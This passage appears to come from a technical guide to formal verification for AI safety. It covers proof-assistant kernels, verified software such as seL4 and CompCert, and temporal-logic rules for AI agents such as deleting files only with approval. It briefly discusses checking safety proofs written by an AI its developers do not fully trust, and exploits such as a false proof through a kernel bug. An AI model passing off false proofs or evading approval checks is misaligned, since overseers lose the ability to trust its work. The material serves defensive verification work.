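### Stored proofs and protected theorems

An older dispute about kernels underlies this. Lean and Rocq store each proof as a term. Isabelle descends from LCF, a system for which Robin Milner and his colleagues designed the programming language ML in the 1970s. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a guide to a small prover, explains the LCF design, in which theorems have a special type and other code can create them only by calling a few trusted functions, one for each rule of inference.

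To conclude Q from P and "P implies Q", as in the earlier example, Lean's tactics build the term `f p` and the kernel checks it. In an LCF-style system, a tactic passes the two known theorems to a kernel function, which returns Q as a new theorem. The system keeps no record of the step, because the function checks it while running and ML's type system stops code outside the kernel from creating theorems.

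Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls stored proofs "dead weight". A proof in Lean can take up tens of megabytes, yet later results never depend on which proof Lean stored, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Paulson also objects to the large kernels that go with stored proofs. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and the false Collatz proof exploited an error in the rules for nested ones, such as trees whose nodes contain lists of trees. Isabelle's code for inductive types is outside the kernel and derives them from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in it can make a definition fail but cannot create a false theorem.

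A proof assistant can store proofs for others to check and still have a small kernel. For example, Wu and colleagues list OpenTheory, a format that systems in the HOL family use to exchange proofs. Paulson does not claim that Isabelle is free of such bugs either. For the greatest confidence, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

The usual argument for storing proofs is that an independent program can recheck them. Paulson replies that he knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that the kernel had missed. After the Collatz incident, an OpenAI system specialised in security found further programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them, so a second check would have stopped anyone who exploited them. Still, a second checker doesn't remove the risk entirely. The Lean release notes describe another kernel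 bug for which nanoda also accepted the false proof.

De Moura's better argument is that the kernel has to be able to check a finished proof in a separate process, because someone who wants to pass off a false proof can write Lean's output files directly or alter its memory. Lean's release notes already describe hostile code as unsafe when it runs in the same process. An LCF-style kernel shares its process with the tactics and depends on ML's type system to protect it from them. The logician Andrej Bauer, on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), had likewise distinguished ordinary mathematics, where people cooperate, from adversarial settings, which have stricter requirements.

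A regulator may well have reason to distrust a safety proof. The proof might come from a company that wants approval and be written by an AI that its developers do not fully trust. With a stored proof, the regulator can run a checker of its own choice and none of the company's code. With Isabelle, the regulator would need to rerun the company's proof scripts in isolation, because they may contain ML code. The archive's editors take the same precaution by building submissions in a sandbox. Lean FRO plans a command that rechecks a project with every kernel shipped with Lean, to make outside checking routine.

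### Three projects

Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip at random. A forward command in cell 8 normally moves it one cell, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it moves two and enters the laboratory. If the robot executes that command at most 100 times in a shift, the probability that it enters the laboratory is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1 per cent, whatever delivery requests it receives. A machine-checked version of this argument needs a theory of Markov decision processes, systems in which a controller chooses an action and chance determines the result.

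Isabelle has a head start here because its archive has contained verified algorithms for solving Markov decision processes since 2021, and it also has several entries on temporal logic. A Lean team could build on mathlib's probability theory, as SampCert did, but would probably have to write more of the model from scratch. Rocq has a package on robot manipulators, which would help more with the mechanics than with the probabilities.

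A second project might be to prove that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, answers correctly on at least 90 per cent of its inputs. The team must import the trained weights into the proof assistant, define the network's matrix operations and, if the theorem is about the deployed network, bound the rounding errors. Lean is ahead because it connects most directly to the software that trains networks. TorchLean, released in May 2026, links it to PyTorch, the usual library for this work. Lean FRO is also building a supported way to call Lean from Python, because it considers it unrealistic to expect AI researchers to switch languages. Isabelle's archive has a 2025 entry on the universal approximation theorem, but that theorem shows only that some network can approximate a given function, not how accurate a particular trained network is. Lean's lead is modest, because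 the team would still have to write the accuracy proof after linking to PyTorch.

For an operating-system component, the choice of proof assistant depends on the programming language. If the component is in C, Isabelle has AutoCorres2 for importing the code and the existing proofs of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Work on seL4 continues. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an urgent need to clarify how the proofs deal with time protection, which guards against leaks through timing, and with the gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it. A team proving something about such a program would still face that gap.

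Lean is the better choice for a new component in Rust, although Aeneas handles only safe Rust. Operating-system code often needs unsafe Rust, which bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks, and Google is building a Lean-based tool for it. If the component were a compiler, Rocq would be the natural choice because the team could learn from CompCert.

### Whether AI translation makes the choice reversible

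Paulson ends his April post by suggesting that AI can easily translate legible proofs between systems, so "you no longer need to worry about which one you choose".

Language models translate statements well when they can see their errors and try again. *MiniF2F in Rocq* (2025), by Viennot, Baudart and colleagues, tested this on miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems that already existed in Lean and Isabelle. The models received each problem in English, Lean and Isabelle and were asked for a Rocq version. The experiments began with simple prompts and ended with conversations in which the model received Rocq's error messages. The models translated 478 of the 488 statements, and experts found three errors in the 150 translations they checked. At that rate, about ten of the 478 would be wrong, even though Rocq accepted them all. The task did not include proofs, and competition problems need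 few definitions of their own, whereas a formal model of a robot needs many.

Proofs are harder to translate. *Babel-formal*, by Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau, tests using stored proof terms to translate proofs between Lean and Rocq. Its trained models read a proof term from one system and write tactics for the other. The method needs matching definitions during translation, but no matching proofs for training. It worked on a benchmark of 14 files with 117 lemmas, and combining it with direct translation by GPT-5 worked best. This is a practical benefit of keeping proof terms, which Isabelle normally does not do.

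Wu and colleagues extended that benchmark to Isabelle and HOL Light and added files that depend on real libraries. Each model had one attempt and saw no error messages. The best model, GPT-5.5, translated 29.7 per cent of the self-contained proof files but only 5.2 per cent of those that used libraries. Whether two systems shared a logic made little difference. Of 322 translated statements that Lean had accepted, an automatic test confirmed that 174 (54 per cent) meant the same as the original. The test misses some equivalent pairs, so the true share may be higher.

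These success rates are a poor forecast for late 2026 because Wu and colleagues did not test the newest AI provers, which work for hours, search libraries and correct their own errors. *Lean2Isabelle* gives a better idea of how translation may develop. Given a correct Isabelle statement, its trained model produced a valid proof for 54.3 per cent of one test set when it could see the Lean proof and 45.3 per cent when it could not, so most of its successes did not need the original proof. As AI provers improve, a team that changes systems could translate its definitions and statements and have the AI prove everything afresh. However, the model's success rate fell to 39.1 per cent when it also had to translate the statement.

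Some translations avoid the problem of changing what a statement means. A Rocq plugin mechanically imports files exported from Lean. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) reports 1,276 translated statements with proofs that they match the originals.

AI therefore removes much of the work of moving proofs to another proof assistant, but a team that chose wrongly would still have to check every translated definition and replace the tools that connect the proof to C code or PyTorch. A team unsure of its choice can reduce this work by defining its robot, controller and specification in self-contained files from the start, using as few library definitions as possible.

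## Proving mathematics and verifying software

The corridor robot needs two kinds of proof. One is mathematical, such as the argument that the robot has at most a 1 per cent chance of slipping into the laboratory during a shift. The other must show that the robot's program blocks the forward command when it should. The same kernel can check both, but writing them takes different skills.

*Formalizing mathematics* means writing definitions, theorems and proofs that mathematicians already understand in a form that a proof assistant can check. *Software verification* means proving that a program meets its specification on every input.

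### Where the difficulty lies

Formalized mathematics depends heavily on definitions and statements general enough for other people to reuse. The robot's 1 per cent bound relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their chances. A team could prove this for exactly 100 forward commands, but mathlib's theorem covers any sequence of sets and any measure of their size, so it also applies to areas and volumes. Mathlib also has a single definition of a limit for sequences, functions near a point and functions at infinity, so its contributors had to prove the rule for the limit of a sum only once.

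The statement of a theorem rarely changes once mathematicians agree on it, which makes the work of proving it easy to share. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how people shared this work for the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below a given size. The organisers split the proof into goals and mapped how the goals depended on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each took a goal, and a workshop group finished the rest in five eight-hour days.

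Software proofs are usually longer and less interesting than mathematical ones, according to Jason Gross, a Rocq developer who also works on proofs about neural networks (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 interview with Filan). Proving that a program never reads past the end of an array can require checking thousands of nearly identical cases. Gross thinks the most interesting step is finding a property general enough to hold on every pass through a loop.

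Unlike mathematicians, software verifiers also need a *semantics* for the programming language, which is a precise account of what each instruction does, and a model of the computer's memory. If several threads run at once, the proof must cover every order in which their steps can occur. The work is also harder to divide among people. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) quotes members of the team behind seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, who found that the interfaces between parts of their proof "are rarely small or stable".

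### Binary search with and without overflow

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The version below is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function returns the first position whose element is at least `x`, or the length of the list if no such position exists.

```
method Search(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (lo: int)
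  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures 0 <= lo <= a.Length
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < x
  ensures forall i :: lo <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] >= x
{
  lo := 0;
  var hi := a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < x
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] >= x
  {
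    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; } else { hi := mid; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the assumption that the list is sorted, and the `ensures` lines are the specification. The loop invariant is that the range from `lo` to `hi` stays inside the list, everything before `lo` is less than `x`, and everything from `hi` onwards is at least `x`.

At the start nothing lies before `lo` or after `hi`, so the invariant holds. On each pass `lo` is less than `hi`, so `mid` is at least `lo` and less than `hi`. Because the list is sorted, if the element at `mid` is less than `x`, so is everything before it, and `lo` can move to `mid + 1`. Otherwise everything from `mid` onwards is at least `x`, and `hi` can move to `mid`. The range shrinks on every pass, so the loop ends with `lo` equal to `hi`, and the invariant is then the specification.

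This proof is correct for Dafny's type `int`, which contains all the integers, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion elements and `x` is in the upper half. After one pass, `lo` is 750,000,001 and `hi` is still 1.5 billion, so their sum exceeds this limit. On most processors it wraps round to about −2.04 billion, and the program looks for an element at position −1.02 billion. Tests on lists of a few thousand elements would not reveal this.

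For 32-bit integers the verifier therefore has an extra obligation, to prove that `lo + hi` is at most 2³¹ − 1. The invariant shows only that each number separately is within the limit, so their sum could be nearly twice as large. The obligation is false for long lists, and the programmer has to change the code:

```
var mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
```

Because 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`, the difference `hi - lo` lies between 0 and `hi`. Adding half of it to `lo` gives at most `hi`, so no step overflows. The two formulas give the same midpoint over the integers, and the rest of the proof still works.

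If the programmer replaces `int` with a type restricted to 32 bits, Dafny generates the extra obligation and reports an error at `lo + hi`. With `int`, the proof covers Dafny's compiled program, which uses integers of any size and runs more slowly. The proof does not cover the same algorithm copied into C.

### Separation logic and refinement

Binary search only reads memory. When a program also writes to memory, the verifier has to track which earlier facts each write may have made false. If `p` and `q` might be the same address, writing to `p` could change the value at `q`. *Separation logic* adds a connective, ∗, for facts about separate parts of memory. The formula (`p` ↦ 3) ∗ (`q` ↦ 5) means that `p` holds 3 in one part of memory and `q` holds 5 in another, so the two addresses must differ. After the program writes 4 to `p`, the formula becomes (`p` ↦ 4) ∗ (`q` ↦ 5), with no separate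 argument needed that `q` kept its value. More generally, a proof about a piece of code and the memory it uses remains valid when the program has other memory elsewhere. This *frame rule* lets people verify a function once and use the result in any larger program. In concurrent programs, each thread can own a part of memory that the others may not touch.

*Refinement* connects descriptions of a system at different levels of detail. The seL4 team described its kernel at three levels. At the top level, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run. The middle level picks by priority, and the C code does the same with queues and pointers. A lower level refines a higher one if the higher level allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, the team defined which states of the two levels correspond, then showed that whenever the lower level takes a step from a corresponding state,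 the higher level can take a matching step, and the resulting states correspond again. This is an invariant proof about both levels at once. Because the C code refines the middle level, which refines the top level, a limit that holds for every behaviour of the top level also holds for the C code.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The seL4 kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C but not the assembly or start-up code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof. It was 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those were spent on tools and libraries, many of which later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took just over two person-years.

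The refinement proof from the top level to the middle one took eight person-years, 80 per cent of which went into establishing invariants. The proof from the middle level to the C code took less than three person-years and uncovered 144 defects in code that student projects were already using. Most were typing errors, misread specifications or code that nobody had updated after a change, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

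CompCert is a verified C compiler. Its main theorem is that if the source program never does anything undefined, the compiled program behaves the same way as the source program. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, reports 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years of work. The proof makes up 76 per cent of the lines and the compiler 14 per cent. By 2018 the total had reached about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

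A compiler decides which variables share a processor register by colouring a graph, and the colouring method is hard to prove correct. Leroy avoided that proof in CompCert by letting an unverified program choose the colours. Its colouring serves as a certificate, and a small verified checker stops the compilation if the colouring is wrong.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, suggest two reasons why verifying a kernel takes more effort than verifying a compiler. First, a compiler's correctness has a concise statement, whereas a kernel's top-level description takes 4,900 lines. Second, a compiler is a series of separate passes, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a kernel depend on one another.

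The work of verifying software depends heavily on the length of its specification. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, cites studies of seL4 which found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and that proof length grows with the square of the size of the property. Doubling the specification would then quadruple the work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, puts the kernel's cost at $350 a line, too high for a whole operating system. The designers instead divide their system into small modules with simple specifications and use seL4 to keep the modules apart. If the square law holds, verifying ten equal modules takes a tenth of the work of verifying one block of their combined size.

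Gross told Filan that verifying a program has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof work per line of code. The figures below roughly agree, though some counts include specifications or libraries. Most of the figures come from Fisher and colleagues and the projects' own reports.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert compiler | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 |
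| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 |
| seL4 kernel (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | 35 |
| Zephyr memory manager | 400 | 18,200 | 45 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

*Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) verifies 400 lines of memory management code in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. The verification took 14 person-months, and the paper attributes its high proof-to-code ratio to concurrency. At Gross's ratios of 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code, the 30 million lines of Linux would need between 300 million and 3 billion lines of proof, which is realistic only if AI provers write them.

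Changes to the code require further proof work. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined existing ones, the code took a day to write and the proof took less than a week to update. Adding a faster way for programs to reply to one another changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Even so, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the proof had stayed current for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code evolved.

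### Attacks on verified systems

HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether verified software could withstand attackers. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At each stage a "Red Team" of professional hackers had six weeks to break in, with full access to the source code and documentation.

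Fisher and colleagues report that a Red Team of hackers could take over the original quadcopter in flight. The researchers then replaced much of its software, using languages that prevent memory errors. They proved that the whole new system had no memory errors, dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and would eventually deliver every valid message it received to the motor controller. The Red Team could not break into this version.

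For the next trial, the researchers used seL4 to separate the critical code from an unverified camera application running on Linux. They gave the hackers full control of the Linux side. During a flight, the hackers destroyed the camera application but could not affect anything else, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. The researchers later added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any behaviour that would take the vehicle out of its permitted area.

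Six weeks without a break-in does not prove that a vehicle is secure, and the trials excluded physical attacks and assumed correct hardware. The researchers also changed the operating system, the programming languages and the design, so safer languages could have contributed more to the first result than the proofs did. The camera trial is better evidence for verification, because the hackers were already inside the system and failed to break the separation that the seL4 team had proved.

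Random testing of C compilers allows a more direct comparison between verified and unverified code. Fisher and colleagues describe Csmith, a testing tool that had found 325 bugs in various compilers by 2011. The bugs it found in CompCert were in an unverified front end and in the model of the hardware. Six CPU-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, but did find bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested.

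### Why checking can slow down faster than code grows

A computer may take too long to check a finished proof. Gross told Filan that checking a proof about a 10-line function may take seconds or minutes, and that the time can grow exponentially with the number of lines if the method stays the same. One calculation in his doctoral thesis gave a time of more than 4,000 millennia.

He blames the proof assistant for nearly all of this. The time depends on things that have little to do with the program, such as how many assumptions are in view or how many gaps the user has left to fill in later. If each line of code adds one fact and the proof assistant goes through all the facts again at every step, a 10-line program needs 55 look-ups and a 1,000-line program needs 500,500. So 100 times as much code takes about 9,100 times as long.

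A better algorithm can reduce this slowness somewhat, but it has to improve every stage. *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq* mentions a rewriting method that produces proof terms of linear size. Rocq still could not check these terms in linear time, though in theory it should. Gross estimates that between zero and two performance engineers have worked on Rocq in its roughly 40 years, so many simple improvements probably remain.

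### Tools that generate the obligations

In practice, people use a *verification-condition generator* to write out the cases of a software proof. This tool takes a program with its specification and invariants and produces the logical statements that must hold. For binary search, the statements are that the invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, it implies the specification when the loop ends, `mid` is a valid position, and the loop finishes.

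The generator can find these statements by working backwards through the code. For example, `lo <= hi` must hold after the assignment `lo := mid + 1`. The generator substitutes `mid + 1` for `lo` and gets `mid + 1 <= hi`, which must hold before the assignment. It does, because `mid` is less than `hi`.

Dafny and F*, a language often used for cryptographic code, send such statements to an SMT solver. So does Verus, a verifier for Rust that was the subject of a tutorial at the formal-methods conference FMCAD (2026). The user writes the specification and the invariants, and often doesn't need to do anything else. But the solver can be unstable. It uses heuristics to select which cases of a "for all" statement to try, and the selection depends on exactly how the statement is written. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable can make a proof fail. At Amazon, engineers on a verified authorization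 system found that the instability got worse as the code grew and eventually delayed releases. Amazon's access-policy language Cedar also began in Dafny, and its developers later moved it to Lean.

Lean has its own verification condition generators, including `mvcgen`, which handles programs written in Lean, and Velvet, which works in the style of Dafny. When automation fails to prove a statement that either tool generates, the user can prove it with tactics or by hand. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, whereas Dafny's users have to trust its generator and solver.

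Aeneas translates Rust programs into ordinary Lean functions that do not modify memory. This is possible because the Rust compiler already enforces a rule like the one behind ∗. While one part of a safe Rust program can change a piece of data, no other part can use it. Lean users therefore don't need separation logic for such code. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because verifiers have to reconstruct the properties its programmers relied on. According to Lean's developers, however, the team behind Microsoft's SymCrypt verifies Rust as its engineers write it and adapts the proofs when they optimise the code for new processors.

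The same developers explained in 2026 why Lean's generators had not worked at scale. Their new framework, SymM, ran faster than Lean's ordinary tactics on a test program devised by Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google. The program reads a number *b*, copies it into *a*, and then repeatedly doubles *a* and subtracts *b*. Since 2*b* − *b* = *b*, every repetition leaves *a* unchanged and needs the same short proof.

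Ordinary tactics are designed for people proving one theorem at a time, and they do general work, such as inferring types, that a generator can skip. SymM has faster versions of these tactics. It stores repeated expressions once and reuses simplifications from one step in the next. According to de Moura's abstract for the Beneficial AI Foundation's workshop *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), SymM only adds to its list of known facts, so comparing expressions takes little computation. Lean's developers want to use it for Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation, because they say verification would otherwise be too slow.

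### Which skill each safety task needs

Most parts of a provable-safety project need some of both skills, in different proportions.

| Task | Mathematics | Software verification |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding the chance that the robot enters the laboratory | Probability and decision processes | Proof that the controller's code matches the model |
| A geofence or other safety monitor | Little, unless the vehicle's motion is complicated | Machine arithmetic, and isolation from unverified code |
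| A checker for AI-produced certificates | Theorem that a valid certificate implies safety | Proof that the checker computes correctly |
| The accuracy of a trained network | Inequalities about large matrices | Rounding errors, if the theorem covers the deployed network |
| The software that runs a language model | Definition of the function the network computes | Refinement, memory and concurrency |

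Donaldson and colleagues have begun work on the last of these in Keystone, a UK government-funded project. The specification is unusually clear for such a large system, because a language model's output is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The team has to prove that fast implementations still refine this function when they reorganise memory, store earlier results and process many users' requests together. Such a proof would show that the software runs the model faithfully, but not that the model's answers are safe.

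Some skills transfer well between proving mathematics and verifying software. Both involve reading goals, searching libraries and breaking long arguments into lemmas. An induction often fails until the mathematician proves a stronger claim, and finding a loop invariant is the same problem. Donaldson, who had spent years in software verification but had never used Lean, made rapid progress on a sizeable theorem about Turing machines with AI assistance. One experienced researcher's success is limited evidence, and Donaldson expects AI to help people become productive without giving them deep expertise.

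Habits from one field can cause mistakes in the other. Someone used to the integers may not think of overflow, and someone used to verifying one program at a time may write definitions too specific to reuse. The software proof also has to establish what the probability proof assumes. For example, the 1 per cent bound assumes that the robot executes the risky command at most 100 times in a shift. If the controller keeps that count in memory and restarts halfway through, the count may return to zero and the robot may execute the command 200 times. The probability proof would still be correct, but the software proof has to show that the count survives a restart.

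## Writing specifications for agents in temporal and probabilistic logic

The corridor robot's main rule, that its cell number must be below 10, concerns one moment at a time. Rules for AI agents often also concern the order of events. For example, a company might let an agent delete files only after a person approves the deletion. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, and add probabilities where they cannot rule out harm completely. The formulas are short, but even experts often get them wrong.

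### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes *traces*, which are sequences of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … Each state records which basic statements are true at that step. In standard LTL, traces are infinite. Below, σ is a trace and σ(j) is the part of σ from step j onwards.

| Formula | Name | True of σ when |
|---|---|---|
| `p` | basic statement | p is true in s₀ |
| `X φ` | next | φ is true of σ(1) |
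| `G φ` | always | φ is true of σ(j) for every j |
| `F φ` | eventually | φ is true of σ(j) for some j |
| `φ U ψ` | until | ψ is true of σ(j) for some j, and φ is true of σ(i) for every i before j |
| `φ W ψ` | weak until | either `φ U ψ` or `G φ` is true of σ |

A system satisfies a formula if every trace it can produce does. The robot's specification, `G (cell < 10)`, is a *safety* property because a finite run that enters the laboratory breaks it. The formula `G (request → F delivered)` means that a delivery eventually follows every request. No finite run can break it, because the delivery might still come later, so it is a *liveness* property.

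The English word "until" is less precise than the operator U. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people take this to mean that the motor stops on arrival, but `on U destination` is also true if the motor keeps running. U requires the robot to arrive eventually, whereas W also holds if the motor stays on for ever and the robot never arrives.

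### An agent that may delete files only with approval

Let `d` mean that the agent deletes a file at this step, and `a` that a person approves a deletion at this step. Each step of the agent's log records one event, so `a` and `d` are never both true at the same step.

The formula `¬d U a`, which seems to translate "no deletion until an approval", rejects an agent that never deletes anything and never gets an approval, because U requires that an approval eventually occur. Replacing U with W fixes this. A worse problem is that neither formula restricts anything after the first approval, so a single approval on Monday allows every deletion for the rest of the week.

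A rule that demands a fresh approval each time has two parts:

```
(¬d W a) ∧ G (d → X (¬d W a))
```

The left part forbids deletions before the first approval. After every deletion, the right part forbids the agent from deleting again, starting at the next step, until a new approval arrives. In the table, a dash stands for a step of other work.

| Trace | `¬d U a` | `¬d W a` | Fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
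| `– –` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `d a` | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `a d` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `a d d` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `a d a d` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `a a d d` | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The company may not expect the result in the last row, where a person approved two deletions in advance but the formula allows only one. The formula also doesn't connect an approval with a particular file, so an agent with permission to delete a temporary file could delete the payroll database instead. Giving each file *f* its own statements, `a_f` and `d_f`, and requiring the formula to hold for every file solves both problems, provided the two approvals were for different files.

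### When the trace ends

An agent's session eventually ends, so its traces are finite. In finite-trace LTL, G and F cover only the remaining steps, and the specification writer has to decide what "next" means at the last step. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues describe two options in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. *Strong next* requires a next step to exist, so it is false at the last step, while *weak next* does not and is true there.

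Suppose a person approves a deletion, the agent deletes the file and the session ends. With strong next, this trace breaks the fresh-approval rule even though the agent did everything right. The rule therefore needs weak next, which the table above assumes. A rule requiring the agent to log each deletion at the next step, `G (d → X log)`, needs strong next, because otherwise the agent could avoid logging a deletion by ending the session right after it.

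Some planning tools instead make a finite trace infinite by repeating its last state forever. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* shows that this convention preserves all the equivalences of ordinary LTL. Some of them fail under strong next. For instance, `¬X a` and `X ¬a` are equivalent on infinite traces, but at the last step of a finite trace `¬X a` is true and `X ¬a` is false. However, if a session ends with an approved deletion, repeating the last state produces endless deletions with no new approval, which violates the deletion rule. Adding a final "session over" step to every log avoids this.

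### Requirements that hold vacuously

Suppose the company also requires that, after a person withdraws an approval, the agent delete nothing until it gets a new one. With `r` for a withdrawal, the formula is `G (r → (¬d W a))`, and a model checker confirms that the agent satisfies it.

However, the log records withdrawals under the name `cancel`, so `r` is never true. An implication with a false left side is true, so the formula holds *vacuously*, whatever the agent deletes.

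To test for this, the writer replaces the right side of the implication with `false` and runs the model checker again. The new formula, `G (r → false)`, means that no withdrawal ever happens. If the agent satisfies this formula too, the original result was no evidence about deletions. A vacuous result is sometimes harmless. An agent with read-only access satisfies the fresh-approval rule vacuously, and the company may be happy with that.

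### Limits on the probability of harm

Probabilistic temporal logic applies to models such as the slipping robot's Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the controller's actions, possibly based on the history. The model, a policy π and a starting state together determine the probability Pr^π(φ) that the trace satisfies φ.

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds formulas such as `P≤0.01 [F harm]`. In a Markov decision process, this formula is true in a state if Pr^π(F harm) from that state is at most 0.01 for every policy π. PCTL allows only simple formulas inside the brackets, but its extension PCTL* allows any LTL formula.

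A specification that limits an agent's probability of causing harm must define the period the limit covers. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm in each episode. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one harmful episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep the chance over all 100 episodes to 1 per cent, the limit for each episode would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

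Episodes may not be independent, because copies of the same agent share the same weaknesses. Suppose each of 100 episodes has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. If they all go wrong together or not at all, the chance of any harm is 1 per cent, but any harm would involve all 100 episodes. If no two can both go wrong, the chance of any harm is 100 per cent. The expected number of harmful episodes is one in every case, so a specification may need to limit both the chance of any harm and its total amount.

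A probability bound can cover one policy or all of them. Suppose a disk is nearly full, and the agent can either ask a person which files to delete or choose them itself. In the model, the chance of losing data that somebody needs is 0.1 per cent if it asks and 5 per cent if it chooses. An agent that always asks stays within a 1 per cent limit, but `P≤0.01 [F harm]` is false because it covers all policies, including the one where the agent chooses. If a permission system blocks unapproved deletions, the model no longer includes the option to choose, and the bound holds for all policies.

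The bound for all policies is more useful for a language model, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the model makes its decisions and still holds after retraining. A bound for one policy requires an analysis of the network. It can also permit behaviour the company wants to forbid. For example, an agent that chooses the files itself one time in ten has a 0.59 per cent chance of losing needed data, which is within the limit. The company therefore still needs the approval rule.

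Sometimes no policy can meet an absolute limit. If leaving the disk alone leads to a crash that loses data with probability 3 per cent, even an idle agent exceeds 1 per cent. For such cases Ammann suggests bounding the probability of harm relative to a world in which the system does nothing:

```
Pr^π(F harm) − Pr^idle(F harm) ≤ 0.01
```

An agent with a 3.5 per cent chance of harm satisfies this limit, because it adds only half a percentage point. The limit compares two policies, so a single `P≤p` formula cannot express it.

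The writer has to define the idle policy carefully, because doing nothing may be harmless before the agent starts moving a database and disastrous halfway through. The subtraction can also hide harm, since an agent that prevents every crash but deletes needed files in 3 per cent of cases scores zero, even though different people lose their data.

### How often people get specifications wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly in a talk and the audience didn't notice. They first had 90 students write and answer questions to find out which ones caused mistakes, then put the most revealing questions to three more groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

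| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing LTL from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining LTL in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The researchers had all used LTL before. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without G, the right-hand part of the fresh-approval rule would apply only if the agent's first action was a deletion. When explaining formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud also misread U as W.

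Experts in finite traces did no better. In the later survey by Greenman and colleagues, 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics got about 34 per cent of their formulas wrong. Two classes of students who had just had lectures on the subject did better, with 21 and 25 per cent wrong.

When asked to write "Red is on exactly once" as a formula, 14 people across the surveys wrote `F (red ∧ X G ¬red)`. This requires red to be on at some point and off from then on, but it allows red to have been on any number of times before. "No deletion until an approval" has a similar flaw, because it restricts deletions only before the first approval and leaves the rest of the trace free.

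These error rates probably overstate those in a real project. The symposium attendees initially had 15 minutes for the survey, and none of the surveys required people to test their formulas with a model checker. But the questions were about three lights or three features of a train, which are much simpler than an agent's work.

Reading a finished specification is hard too. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the operators above. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases.

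The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. People tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

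Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, which suggests that the main difficulty is imagining all the traces a formula allows. Most participants were new to formal logic and all were new to the game, so trained auditors would probably do better. But the task closely resembles an auditor's job, and accepting a specification that allows a loss is the most dangerous mistake an auditor can make. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

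### Translating prose with language models

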